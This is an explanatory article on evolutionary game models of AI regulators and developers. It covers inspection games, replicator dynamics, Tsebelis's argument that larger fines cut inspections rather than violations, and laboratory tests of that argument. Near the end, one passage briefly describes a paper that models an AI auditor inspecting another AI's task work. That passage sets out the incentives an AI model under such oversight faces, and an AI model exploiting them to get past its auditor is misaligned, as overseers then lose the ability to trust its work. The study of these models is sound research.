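# What regulator–developer evolutionary game models can and cannot say about AI safety compliance

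## How an evolutionary game represents regulators and developers

Developers (here, firms that build AI systems and choose whether to follow safety rules) can make their systems safer by, for example, testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, paying outside auditors, or delaying a launch when the tests go badly. These measures take money or time, and a rival that skips them may reach the market first. Governments can require such measures, but a rule may change little unless someone checks compliance, which also costs money. Evolutionary game models are small mathematical models of this situation. Researchers use them to study whether developers will pay for safety when skipping it is faster and cheaper, and whether anyone will pay to check that they comply.

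Regulator–developer games build on earlier models of crime and inspection. In the late 1960s the economist Gary Becker modelled an offender as weighing the gain from a crime against the likelihood and severity of punishment. In the same decade, game theorists working on arms control made the inspector a player too. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model of an inspector who verifies that another party keeps to a legal obligation which that party may have an interest in violating. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the idea from disarmament to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Researchers on pollution and industrial safety later combined it with evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists developed to study animal conflict. In *Evolutionary Game Analysis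 of Carbon Emission Reduction between Government and Enterprises*, for instance, two firms choose whether to cut emissions while a government chooses whether to regulate them. Since about 2020 a fairly small group of researchers, many of them working with The Anh Han of Teesside University, has applied the method to AI. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), for example, models users, developers and regulators together.

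### Players, strategies and payoffs

The simplest version has two kinds of player, each with two strategies. A developer either complies with the safety rules or violates them, and a regulator either inspects or does not. Each combination of strategies gives each player a payoff, which is a number representing what that player gains or loses.

Suppose a product earns its developer 10, safety measures cost 4, and the fine for a violation is 8. An inspection costs the regulator 2 and always detects a violation. If a violation goes undetected, the regulator loses 5, which represents public harm and the resulting blame. The fine goes to the treasury, so the regulator earns nothing by imposing it. These numbers are illustrative. In each cell below, the developer's payoff comes first.

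| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 6, −2 | 6, 0 |
| **Developer violates** | 2, −2 | 10, −5 |

In every cell of this table, one side could do better by changing its choice. If regulators never inspect, a developer does better by violating (10 against 6). Once developers violate, a regulator does better by inspecting (−2 against −5). Once regulators inspect, a developer does better by complying (6 against 2). When everyone complies, a regulator can save 2 by not inspecting, and the cycle repeats.

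The game has a mixed equilibrium, a pair of choice frequencies at which neither side can gain by changing its own frequency. If x is the compliance rate and y is the inspection rate, a violator earns 10 − 8y on average, which equals the complier's 6 when y = 0.5. A regulator who does not inspect expects to lose 5(1 − x), which equals the inspection cost of 2 when x = 0.6. So at equilibrium, regulators inspect half the time and developers comply 60% of the time. The developer's payoffs determine the inspection rate and the regulator's payoffs determine the compliance rate, so a larger fine can change inspection instead of compliance.

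Some models do not include the regulator as a player. *Trust or Check?* (2026), for example, has populations of users and developers only, and builds regulation into the payoffs. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means that enforcement effort cannot rise or fall in response to what developers do.

### From rational choice to imitation

In the mixed equilibrium, regulators inspect exactly half the time, and a developer earns 6 whether or not it complies. It therefore has no particular reason to comply with probability 0.6 rather than 0 or 1. To work out the equilibrium, each side must also know the other's payoffs. This is a demanding assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) cites experiments in which people lack even the consistent preferences that classical game theory requires.

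Evolutionary models assume a large population of developers, each of which either complies or violates, instead of one developer who randomises. The 60% probability becomes a share of firms. Regulators are modelled the same way. The shares change as players copy what has worked well for others of their own kind, rather than calculating what to do.

Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, considered an agent who knows almost nothing about the game and sees only the action and payoff of one other agent in the same role. He looked for rules for copying that never lower the agent's expected payoff. The best of them is to copy an agent who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better that agent did.

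In the table, suppose that regulators inspect 75% of the time. A complier always earns 6. A violator earns 2 when inspected and 10 otherwise, or 4 on average. A violator that compares itself with a complier sees a payoff 4 higher than its own with probability 0.75, so its tendency to switch is 0.75 × 4 = 3. A complier that compares itself with a violator sees a payoff 4 higher with probability 0.25, so its tendency to switch is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Copying therefore produces a net tendency towards compliance of 3 − 1 = 2, which equals the gap between the average payoffs, 6 and 4, even though no developer computes an average.

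A switch can occur only when a player of one sort looks at a player of the other sort, and the chance of such a pairing is proportional to x(1 − x). Putting the two pieces together gives the replicator equation for two strategies:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff from complying − payoff from violating)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the compliance rate changes. The equation is a special case of the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average in its population. For the table above, developers and regulators get one equation each:

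dx/dt = x(1 − x)(8y − 4)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3 − 5x)

If 20% of developers comply and 75% of regulators inspect at the start, compliance rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.32 per unit of time, and inspection at 0.75 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.375. After a tenth of a unit of time, compliance has risen to about 23.2% and inspection to about 78.8%. A computer repeats this step many times to trace the whole path. The unit of time is arbitrary, so the path shows the direction and shape of the changes but not how many months or years they take.

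Two limits of the equation matter for AI. First, Schlag's argument shows that copying approximates the replicator dynamics in large populations over short periods, but few companies build the most advanced AI systems. Some models therefore use a finite population, in which both chance and payoff determine which strategy spreads. Second, developers who only imitate each other cannot adopt a strategy that nobody is using. If no developer complies, x is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and compliance never appears, however high its payoff would be.

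### Stable states

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when all developers comply and when none do, so both extremes are always resting points for the developers, whatever the payoffs. The fact that the rates have stopped changing is therefore weak evidence that they would persist. Modellers look for a stable state, which is a combination of frequencies to which the system returns after a small disturbance. They test for one by changing the frequencies slightly and checking whether the deviation shrinks.

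If the fine in the example is lowered from 8 to 3, a violator who meets an inspector earns 7, still more than the complier's 6, so violating earns more than complying at every inspection rate. The system moves towards a state in which every developer violates and every regulator inspects. This state is stable because small departures from it shrink. If 1% of developers comply, they earn 1 less than the violators, and after one unit of time only about 0.4% still comply. If 1% of regulators stop inspecting, they lose 5 while the others lose 2, so they gradually resume inspecting. Universal compliance under full inspection is unstable, because the first few violators earn more than the compliers and others copy them.

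The standard way to test stability in larger models is to replace the equations near the resting point with linear ones and compute their eigenvalues, the rates at which disturbances grow or decay. The resting point is stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, as in the example, where they are −1 and −3. Alalawi and colleagues apply this test to their three-population model.

The compliance and inspection rates do not always return to a mixed equilibrium after a disturbance. With the original fine of 8, a disturbance from the equilibrium of 60% compliance and 50% inspection neither shrinks nor grows under the replicator equations, so the two rates keep circling that point.

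### How to read a result

Such a model predicts where behaviour will drift if the payoffs are in a given order. If the fine exceeds the cost of safety, and an unnoticed violation lowers the regulator's payoff more than an inspection does, the rates of inspection and violation circle a point where some regulators inspect and some developers violate. If the fine is smaller than the cost of safety, violation takes over even when every regulator inspects. Both predictions hold under large changes in the numbers, provided the order stays the same. But the 60% figure depends on the 2 and the 5 in the regulator's payoffs, which aren't based on data, so it deserves no weight until somebody calibrates the model by setting its numbers from measurements.

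A harsher criticism is that a modeller can obtain nearly any result by adjusting the dynamics and the starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this objection and a common defence, which is that the models answer "how possibly" questions by showing that ordinary, imperfectly rational players could produce some pattern. The defence is weak when the pattern has already been observed, because no one doubted that it was possible. The objection applies less to AI regulation than to most subjects, because many of the regimes under discussion do not exist yet. It is an open question whether a regime with large fines and poorly motivated inspectors could fail, so a model in which it fails is useful to a legislator, even though it does not show how likely the failure is. Alalawi and colleagues modestly describe their model as a tool for thinking through the assumptions behind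 a policy.

### Three meanings of validation

Papers in this literature use "validation" and similar words for exercises that deserve very different amounts of confidence. Sometimes the word means only that the authors simulated their own equations. *Exploration of forestry carbon sequestration practice path in Guizhou province* has a section headed "Model validation" that sets payoffs such as 2, 3 and 4, partly from expert opinion, and runs the model in MATLAB. *Evolutionary Game Analysis of Behavior Strategies of Multiple Stakeholders*, a paper on care for the elderly, also uses MATLAB to "verify" four equilibrium points it had already derived. Such a simulation can expose a mistake in the algebra, but it cannot show that the model is wrong about the world, because both the prediction and the data come from the model.

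Comparing a model with experimental behaviour is a stronger test if the model was built before the results were known. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind that raised their risk of a setback. Before collecting data, they registered the hypothesis that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely. They found no difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. They then built an evolutionary model with four strategies suggested by the data, and adjusted the strength of imitation and the amount of random switching to get the best fit. The fitted model reproduces the broad pattern across three risk levels. This fit is informative,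 but it does not yet show that the model can predict behaviour, because the model was shaped after the results were known. Players also had no opportunity during the race to see other pairs' earnings and copy the successful ones, so the comparison tests the model's mix of behaviour but not the copying process that produces it.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models play this race with the evolutionary model, in which the most common strategy becomes more cautious as risk rises. The seven language models tested did not follow a shared policy. The paper does not treat this as evidence against the evolutionary model, because that model describes which strategies spread in a population of imitators, and a language model answering a prompt is not sampled from such a population.

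The most demanding exercise is to predict field data on inspections and violations before the outcome is known. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection from 2 to 1 should raise average compliance from 60% to 80%. A researcher could record such a forecast before a regulator acquires a cheaper auditing method, then count violations afterwards. The count could not rely on routine inspections, which miss violations at firms that nobody visits. Alalawi and colleagues leave real-world tests of their predictions to future research. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, found few attempts to quantify what proposed AI regulations would do. They call for calibration with field data in research on mixed populations of humans and AI systems, but for studying AI regulation they list only models, policy scenarios, experiments and simulations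 with language models.

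## Why a larger fine can change inspection instead of compliance

With a fine of 8, the example in the previous section has an equilibrium at which regulators inspect half the time and 40% of developers violate the rules. If the fine doubles to 16, a violator earns 10 − 16y on average, which equals the complier's 6 when y = 0.25. The larger fine therefore reduces the inspection rate from a half to a quarter, while the share of developers who violate the rules stays at 40%.

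### The inspection game in general form

The result does not depend on these numbers. Let g be what a developer gains from a violation, such as the money it saves by skipping safety tests, and let p be the fine it pays if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the inspector k, and catching a violator is worth r to the inspector, which may be a bonus, public credit or, as in the example, avoiding harm and blame. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives the payoffs below for a potential criminal and a police officer, and the same table applies to a developer and an inspector. The developer's payoff comes first.

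| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer violates** | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| **Developer complies** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

The game assumes that p is greater than g, so a violator who is inspected would have done better by complying, and that r is greater than k, so an inspector gains by inspecting a violator.

If inspectors check a share y of the time, a developer earns g − yp on average by violating and 0 by complying. These payoffs are equal when y = g/p. If developers violate a share v of the time, an inspector earns vr − k on average by inspecting and 0 by not inspecting. These payoffs are equal when v = k/r. Together, these two frequencies are the game's mixed equilibrium, and the inspection and violation rates circle it under the replicator equations.

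The fine p appears in the formula for inspection but not in the formula for violations. When the fine rises, inspection falls by just enough to keep the average fine per violation, yp, equal to g. In the example, g is 4, p is 8, k is 2 and r is 5. Out of 1,000 opportunities, developers violate the rules 400 times and inspectors catch 200 of the violations, which brings in 1,600 in fines. With a fine of 16, there are still 400 violations, but inspectors catch only 100 of them, which again brings in 1,600. The regulator saves the cost of 250 inspections, but undetected violations rise from 200 to 300. That is a bad trade if inspections are meant to stop unsafe AI systems before release. To reduce violations in this model, a legislature has to make inspections cheaper or catches more valuable to the inspector.

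### Becker's calculation and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

In Becker's model of crime, by contrast, a larger fine can increase compliance because the chance of detection is fixed. Suppose inspectors always visit 40% of developers, whatever the developers do, and a developer gains 4 by violating. A fine of 8 costs a violator 3.2 on average, so the developer violates. A fine of 16 raises that average to 6.4, which is more than the gain, so the developer complies.

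Heyes applies this reasoning to firms with different compliance costs. A firm complies if its cost is no greater than the probability of inspection times the fine. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and inspectors visit half of all firms, a fine of 8 makes the 40% of firms with costs up to 4 comply, and a fine of 16 makes the 80% with costs up to 8 comply.

In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) objected to treating the probability as fixed. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, because the weather does not respond to what people do. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police who also make choices, and who have less reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds. Tsebelis called treating the police like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", and found examples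 of it in work on regulation, international economic sanctions and organisations.

Whether it is a fallacy in a given case depends on how enforcement works. If a statute requires an audit of every large AI model once a year, and the agency has the staff to carry it out, the chance of detection does not depend on the violation rate and Becker's calculation is the right one. If an agency moves its staff to wherever they have recently found violations, Tsebelis's game is the better description. The effect of a larger fine also changes over time. Just after the fine doubles, regulators are still inspecting half the time, so violating loses money and violations fall. Violations rise again only once inspectors have noticed the improvement and cut back.

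### Where the result breaks down

The violation rate settles at k/r, whatever the size of the fine, only while the fine p exceeds the gain g from violating and the value r of a catch to the inspector exceeds the cost k of an inspection. With the fine of 3 from the previous section, which is below the gain of 4, every developer violates the rules. Raising that fine to 5 cuts violations from 100% to 40% and inspection from 100% to 80%. Further increases reduce only inspection. So the argument against larger fines doesn't apply when a developer expects a lead over its rivals to be worth more than the largest fine the law allows. If r is less than k, nobody inspects and every developer violates the rules, whatever the fine.

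Even inside this region, the result can fail when the game has more players or more connections between them. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, stated general conditions under which changing one player's payoffs does not change that player's own behaviour, and found that Tsebelis's claim holds in some cases but not others. Whether it holds depends on how a player is linked to the others, including those in a similar position. The simplest link is between the fine and the inspector's reward. If r rises with p, as it does when a regulator keeps the fines it collects, then k/r falls and a larger fine does reduce violations.

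The result can also change when one inspection covers two developers. Suppose the first developer gains 4 from a violation, the second gains 3, and both face a fine of 8. At equilibrium, inspectors check half the time. The second developer always complies, because its average fine would be 4, and the first violates 40% of the time. If the first developer's fine rises to 16, inspection falls to 37.5%. The first developer now always complies, because its average fine would be 6, and the second violates 40% of the time. The larger fine has stopped the first developer's violations, contrary to Tsebelis's claim, but the total number of violations is unchanged.

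In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Peter Ordeshook argued that a model of law enforcement cannot rely on two-person games alone, and William Bianco argued that the game should be a repeated one. As Rauhut and Junker explain Bianco's point, two sides that meet repeatedly could agree that one will not offend and the other will not inspect. Larger punishments could then reduce crime by making such deals easier to sustain. Rauhut and Junker consider these deals unrealistic outside small towns with few police officers and few inhabitants. Regulating advanced AI would be similar to the small-town case, because a handful of companies build the most advanced systems and would deal with the same officials year after year.

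But the deal cannot require compliance in every round. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, analyse a game between an employer who may inspect and an employee who may shirk. The employee earns 20 per round by working, and also averages 20 per round at the mixed equilibrium. An employee who always works therefore loses nothing if the deal collapses, and earns 35 in a round of shirking without an inspection. The deal survives only if it lets the employee shirk periodically, which gives the employee something to lose, and only if the relationship is likely enough to continue. A developer in the table above is in the same position, since it earns 0 both by complying and at the equilibrium, so an informal understanding with its regulator would have to allow some violations.

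### An inspector who moves first

In the games so far, neither side can bind itself in advance. A regulator might be able to do so through a statute or a multi-year budget that fixes the number of inspections, for example. In the example with a fine of 8, a binding inspection rate slightly above 50% makes every developer comply, and with a fine of 16, a rate slightly above 25% is enough. The larger fine still reduces inspections, but under a binding rate violations stay at zero instead of 40%. However, once everyone complies, each inspection costs 2 and finds no violations, so the regulator is tempted to break its promise.

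A patient regulator may not need to commit formally to an inspection rate. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) proved that a single inspector who plans far ahead, facing a population of would-be offenders who do not, obtains the same payoff as one who can commit. This is an important qualification for evolutionary models in which regulators only imitate each other, because a real AI regulator is usually one agency that can plan. Commitment is also not always an advantage. Leshem and Tabbach compare an enforcer who commits first with one who waits to see how many people offend and then adjusts, and find that the better approach for the enforcer depends on how strongly each side responds to the other.

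The effect of the inspector's reward also depends on whether the inspector moves first. In the simultaneous game, a higher reward r lowers the violation rate k/r. When the inspector moves first, a stronger incentive to enforce the law leads to more violations, as Andreozzi (2004) showed in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*.

Adding one term to the table shows how this can happen. Suppose the inspector loses d for every violation, detected or not, and still earns r for each one it catches. If it commits to inspecting slightly more often than g/p, everyone complies and its only loss is the cost of inspections, so its payoff is about −kg/p. If it commits to slightly less than g/p, everyone violates, and its payoff is about −d + (r − k)g/p. The inspector therefore prefers compliance only if d is greater than rg/p. With g/p at 0.5 and d at 3, the switch comes at r = 6. Raising the reward from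 5 to 8 moves the inspector from deterring every violation to permitting all of them, because the expected reward from catching violators now exceeds the loss from violations. In the simultaneous game, the same increase reduces violations from 40% to 25%.

The problem here comes from rewarding the inspector for catches, and raising d, the inspector's own stake in preventing violations, reduces it. Legislators who give an AI regulator the power to commit itself would do better to judge it by how many developers comply than by how many it catches. This requires a measure of compliance that does not depend on catches.

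### Laboratory tests of larger fines

Rauhut and Junker tested the simultaneous game with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. A random draw then made half of them inspectors and the other half "inspectees". In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. Each inspectee could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one inspectee, and earned 10 for discovering a theft. In the first experiment, a caught thief lost 6 points in the first 15 rounds and 25 points in the last 15. The second experiment reversed the order.

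The theory predicts theft half the time under both punishments, because k/r is 5/10. Inspection should fall from 5/6 (83%) under the smaller punishment to 5/25 (20%) under the larger one. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the 15 rounds.

| | Predicted | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft, punishment of 6** | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| **Theft, punishment of 25** | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
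| **Inspection, punishment of 6** | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| **Inspection, punishment of 25** | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Going by the midpoints of these ranges, the larger punishment reduced inspection by about 10 to 17 percentage points, whereas the theory predicted a drop of 63. It reduced theft by about 20 points, although the theory predicted no change. Both effects were highly significant, and the effect on theft was stronger. Inspectors inspected less when punishment rose, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but the drop was far too small to cancel the deterrent effect.

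Becker's calculation does not fit the results well either. Under the larger punishment, even with an inspection rate of 31%, players lost an average of 7.75 points in punishment per theft and gained only 5 from it. Players who maximised their earnings against that rate would never have stolen, yet about 40% to 50% of the decisions were thefts.

Rauhut and Junker explain the results by bounded rationality, meaning that people reason and learn imperfectly. They simulated players who estimate the other side's behaviour from their own past rounds. Without randomness, average behaviour matched the mixed equilibrium. Adding noise to the players' estimates made offenders respond more to their own punishment, but no amount of noise reproduced the observed combination of theft and inspection. When randomness was added to the whole decision instead, the simulation came close to the data if decisions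 were roughly half calculation and half chance. Rauhut and Junker chose this proportion after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the outcome depends on the kind of randomness, so the simulation supports their explanation but does not rule out others.

The experiment's design probably weakened the inspectors' response, because each inspector saw only the choices of the people they were matched with and so had little evidence that theft had fallen. An AI regulator that pools the records of all its inspections could notice a drop in violations sooner and cut inspections sooner, which would bring its behaviour closer to the equilibrium. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) also reports that people learn slowly in this game and that larger punishments reduced both inspection and theft. That paper also had 196 subjects in the same two roles, so it is probably not an independent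 replication.

Some evidence suggests that fines can fail to deter even when they don't affect the chance of detection. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis* (Hörisch and Strassmair, 2008), participants could take money from another person, and the experimenters varied the severity and probability of punishment. Comparisons between participants showed that people stole more as the incentives against stealing grew, except when those incentives were very strong. Selfish participants behaved as Becker would predict, so the reversal must have come from the others. A fine may therefore weaken motives for complying that the inspection game's payoffs leave out.

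### Rewards for inspectors and for compliance

The theory also predicts that a larger reward for catching violators reduces violations and leaves inspection unchanged. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 people in a similar game of theft and inspection. Crime fell, as predicted, but inspection rose as well. As in the experiment on punishment, people responded to their own incentives more than the equilibrium predicts. This is fairly good news for a regulator, because the rewards did motivate inspectors, contrary to the prediction. The finding does not contradict Andreozzi's result about rewards, which concerns an inspector who can commit first.

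Nosenzo and colleagues tested how bonuses and fines for employees affect shirking. In their game, an employee who shirks loses a wage if the employer inspects. In equilibrium, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time, but in the basic version of the experiment the rates were 70% and 46%. The researchers then let some employers spend up to 5 points after each round on punishing or rewarding the employee, with each point removing or adding 3 points. A selfish employer would never spend these points, so in theory nothing should change. When employers could use them only after an inspection, shirking fell to 29% with either punishments or rewards. When employers could use them without inspecting, rewards reduced shirking to 15%, while punishments worked no better than when they required an inspection. Employers who had both tools relied mainly on rewards.

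Two details limit what this implies for AI regulation. The employer's earnings revealed whether the employee had worked, even without an inspection. A regulator that has not inspected a developer usually lacks that information and could reward a violator, so the 29% figure is more relevant than the 15%. The incentives were also cheap for the employer. In other sessions, where each point the employer spent changed the employee's earnings by only one point, the researchers found no significant effect on shirking or inspection.

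### What offenders infer about detection

In the equilibrium, developers know that a larger fine comes with fewer inspections. In practice, the fine is public, but the inspection rate often is not. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested what people infer from the fine alone. They ran an online experiment in July and August 2025 with 675 participants in groups of three. One person in each group could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. That person knew the sanction, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the probability of detection. An enforcer had set that probability between 25% and 85%, and higher probabilities cost more. In some groups, one participant set the sanction and another set the probability. In others, one participant set both, or a computer drew the sanction at random.

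Larger sanctions came with a higher probability of detection when a participant chose the sanction, but not when the computer drew it. In the inspection game, larger sanctions come with a lower probability of detection. Most participants chose small sanctions, so the first finding rests on few cases. Only 23 groups chose the second-highest level and 4 chose the highest. In groups where one person set both the sanction and the probability of detection, the pattern may only mean that strict people set both high. Enforcers were also not paid for catching anyone, and the game lasted one round, so they could not learn that offences had become rarer and inspect less. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Tsebelis's mechanism.

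The evidence on beliefs is stronger, because the researchers paid potential takers for accurate guesses and asked each of them about every sanction level. On average, potential takers expected almost the same probability of detection at every level, though takings fell when the sanction was larger. About 34% thought that larger sanctions meant more detection, 33% thought they meant less, and the rest saw no relationship or no clear pattern.

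These beliefs may help explain why theft fell in Leipzig. Offenders who do not expect inspectors to relax when punishment rises will overestimate their chance of being caught. A developer whose lawyers follow a regulator's staffing and past cases is less likely to make that mistake than a participant in a one-round experiment, so a larger fine may deter AI companies less than it deterred participants in the laboratory.

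## How the learning rule changes the prediction

At the mixed equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its behaviour, but players who learn from experience may never reach it. With the same payoffs, violations can rise and fall forever, settle at the equilibrium or disappear, depending on how developers and regulators learn.

### Closed loops under the replicator equations

Let v again be the share of developers that violate the rules and y the inspection rate. In the notation of the previous section, the replicator equations are:

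dv/dt = v(1 − v)(g − yp)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(rv − k)

Violations fall while the inspection rate is above g/p, and inspections fall while the violation rate is below k/r. The two rates therefore cycle around the equilibrium.

Each path comes back exactly to its starting point, because one quantity stays constant along it. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive this quantity. For two populations of equal size, it is:

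v^k × (1 − v)^(r − k) × y^g × (1 − y)^(p − g)

In the running example, where g is 4, p is 8, k is 2 and r is 5, this quantity is v²(1 − v)³y⁴(1 − y)⁴. It is largest at the equilibrium and shrinks to zero as either rate approaches 0 or 100%. Because it stays constant along each path, a path cannot spiral inwards, which would raise it, or outwards, which would lower it. The starting point determines its value and therefore the size of the swing. Every path in the table below starts with 40% of developers violating the rules.

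| Fine | Inspection rate at the start | Lowest violation rate | Highest violation rate | Average over a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 60% | 28% | 53% | 40% |
| 8 | 75% | 13% | 72% | 40% |
| 16 | 50% | 7% | 81% | 40% |

The average of v is the same in every row. Under the second equation, the odds of inspection, y/(1 − y), grow at the proportional rate rv − k. The odds return to their starting value after a full loop, so rv − k averages zero over the loop and v averages k/r, the equilibrium rate.

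In the last row, a legislature doubles the fine while the system is at the old equilibrium. Violations fall from 40% to 7%, then climb to 81% after inspectors cut back. A researcher who stopped counting at the low point would conclude that the fine had eliminated four-fifths of violations.

Ishikawa and Fontanari call these loops, and those in an earlier model by Andreozzi, "stable limit cycles". Strictly, a limit cycle is an isolated loop that nearby paths approach or leave. Here every starting point has its own loop, and a disturbance moves the system to a different loop, where it stays. This matters for prediction because the payoffs alone would determine the size of a true limit cycle. In *Green Licenses and Environmental Corruption*, Antoci, Borghesi and Iannucci (2016) study a similar model of polluting firms and the officials who license them. They correctly conclude that two economies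 with identical rules and sanctions can follow loops of different lengths because they started in different places.

### How small changes in learning break the loops

Nothing pulls the paths inwards or pushes them outwards, so a slight change in the learning rule can do either. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2005) compares two rules in a game between two populations with the same circular structure as the inspection game. One rule is close to Schlag's because a player compares itself with one other member of its own population. It gives closed loops when there are infinitely many players. With any finite number, paths drift outwards until a strategy disappears, but the drift weakens as the population grows.

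The other rule, the Moran process, comes from genetics. A strategy spreads according to how its payoff compares with the population average, so players would need to know that average. Under this rule, paths spiral inwards to the mixed equilibrium above a critical population size. In *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, Claussen (2007) simulated this process with 50 players on each side, and a strategy died out after a few generations. With 10,000 on each side, the system moved towards the equilibrium. Claussen also showed that copying based on payoff differences between pairs of players never draws the system towards the equilibrium.

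How much learners remember also changes the prediction. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* analyses two individual learners, rather than two populations, in a game with the same circular structure. Learners with perfect memory keep reacting to conditions that no longer hold, so they overshoot and their strategies cycle in closed loops. Learners who gradually forget old results converge to the equilibrium.

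A model of AI regulation that uses the replicator equations therefore makes a substantial assumption about how companies and officials learn, and the loops depend on that assumption. How the players learn also matters when they are AI systems. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies an inspection game to an AI model that solves tasks and another that audits its work. Tsebelis's result holds at the equilibrium of this game, but the two models learn their behaviour through training, and the analysis does not guarantee that training converges to that equilibrium.

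### Chance and takeover in finite populations

Ishikawa and Fontanari used a finite population to argue that larger fines do reduce crime in the long run. Their main simulations have 1,000 citizens, who may commit crimes, and 100 inspectors. At each step, the computer picks two pairs at random, each with one citizen and one inspector, and each pair plays one round. The citizen in the first pair may then copy the citizen in the second by Schlag's rule, with a probability proportional to how much better the second citizen did. The first inspector may copy the second in the same way.

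Players have no other way of changing strategy, so once the last criminal gives up crime, it never returns, and the same is true of inspection. Chance eventually leaves all citizens behaving alike and all inspectors behaving alike. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of settings and counted how many ended without crime. An inspection cost 1, catching a criminal was worth 4, and each population started evenly split between its two strategies.

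For a given gain from crime, crime almost always died out when the fine was very large. It also died out when the fine was barely above the gain, and was most likely to take over at intermediate fines. The absolute size of the fine mattered as well as its ratio to the gain. A fine of 10 did not suppress crime effectively even when it was many times the gain.

Large fines work in this model because they send the loop very close to zero crime, where chance can easily remove the last few criminals. A criminal who has paid a large fine is much more likely to switch than an inspector who has wasted the cost of an inspection, so criminals give up before inspectors relax. This comparison requires the two sides' payoffs to be in comparable units. A criminal who would gain 100 by switching is 100 times as likely to do so as an inspector who would gain 1, and the model includes no data to support such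 a ratio.

Small fines succeed because they leave few inspectors idle. If the fine is barely above the gain from crime, the equilibrium inspection rate is close to 100%, and the last idle inspectors tend to switch to inspecting by chance. Criminals then lose a little money on average, and crime very slowly dies out. The inspectors keep paying for inspections that find nothing because they have no idle colleague left to copy. Ishikawa and Fontanari suggest that policy should aim for one extreme or the other, but the case for small fines depends on officials being unable to stop inspecting.

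When inspectors are extremely rare, the fine no longer matters, and the outcome depends on whether the starting crime rate is above or below k/r, which is 25% in these simulations. If it is below, inspecting lowers an inspector's payoff, so all inspectors soon stop and even a mostly law-abiding population becomes entirely criminal. Above that threshold, all inspectors soon inspect and crime dies out. With more inspectors, the starting rate has almost no effect, and crime becomes less likely to take over as their number grows.

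This result depends on how the simulation schedules learning. One citizen and one inspector reconsider at each step, so with 1,000 citizens and 10 inspectors, each inspector has 100 times as many chances to change as each citizen. A small inspectorate therefore reacts almost instantly, whereas a real regulator with few staff and an annual budget would probably adjust slowly.

### What happens if players experiment

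The takeovers are permanent only because nobody experiments. In *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2004) studied imitators who very occasionally try a strategy at random. If these experiments are rare enough, each newly tried strategy either dies out or takes over before the next experiment. The population therefore spends almost all its time in uniform states, in which everyone does the same thing, and a modeller needs to track only those states and the chances of moving between them. In *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, Veller and Hayward (2015) extended this method to games with separate populations, such as developers and inspectors.

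With this method, fines lose most of their effect in the inspection game. In each of the four uniform states, one side would do better by switching, so the first player on that side to switch earns more than its peers, and they copy it. The system keeps moving from one uniform state to the next in the same cycle as before.

Under Ishikawa and Fontanari's copying rule, nobody copies a lower earner, so each of these experiments is certain to spread. The time spent in each state is the wait for the next successful experiment. Developers' experiments end one state in which all developers violate and one in which all comply, and inspectors' experiments end another of each. So if players are equally likely to experiment in either direction, developers spend half the time violating, whatever the fine. Under rules that sometimes copy a lower earner, a larger fine shortens the periods in which developers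 violate despite inspections, but not the periods without inspections.

Large fines therefore work in the finite-population model only if nobody tries a violation once violations have disappeared. This condition is unlikely to hold in the AI industry, because new companies enter it and existing ones change their management.

### One regulator that plans ahead

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) replaced the population of inspectors who copy each other with a single inspector facing a large population of imitators. The inspector sees the current violation rate and chooses the inspection rate that maximizes its payoff. Each additional inspection costs more than the one before. The inspection rate rises and falls with violations without delay, and both rates settle at an equilibrium instead of circling it.

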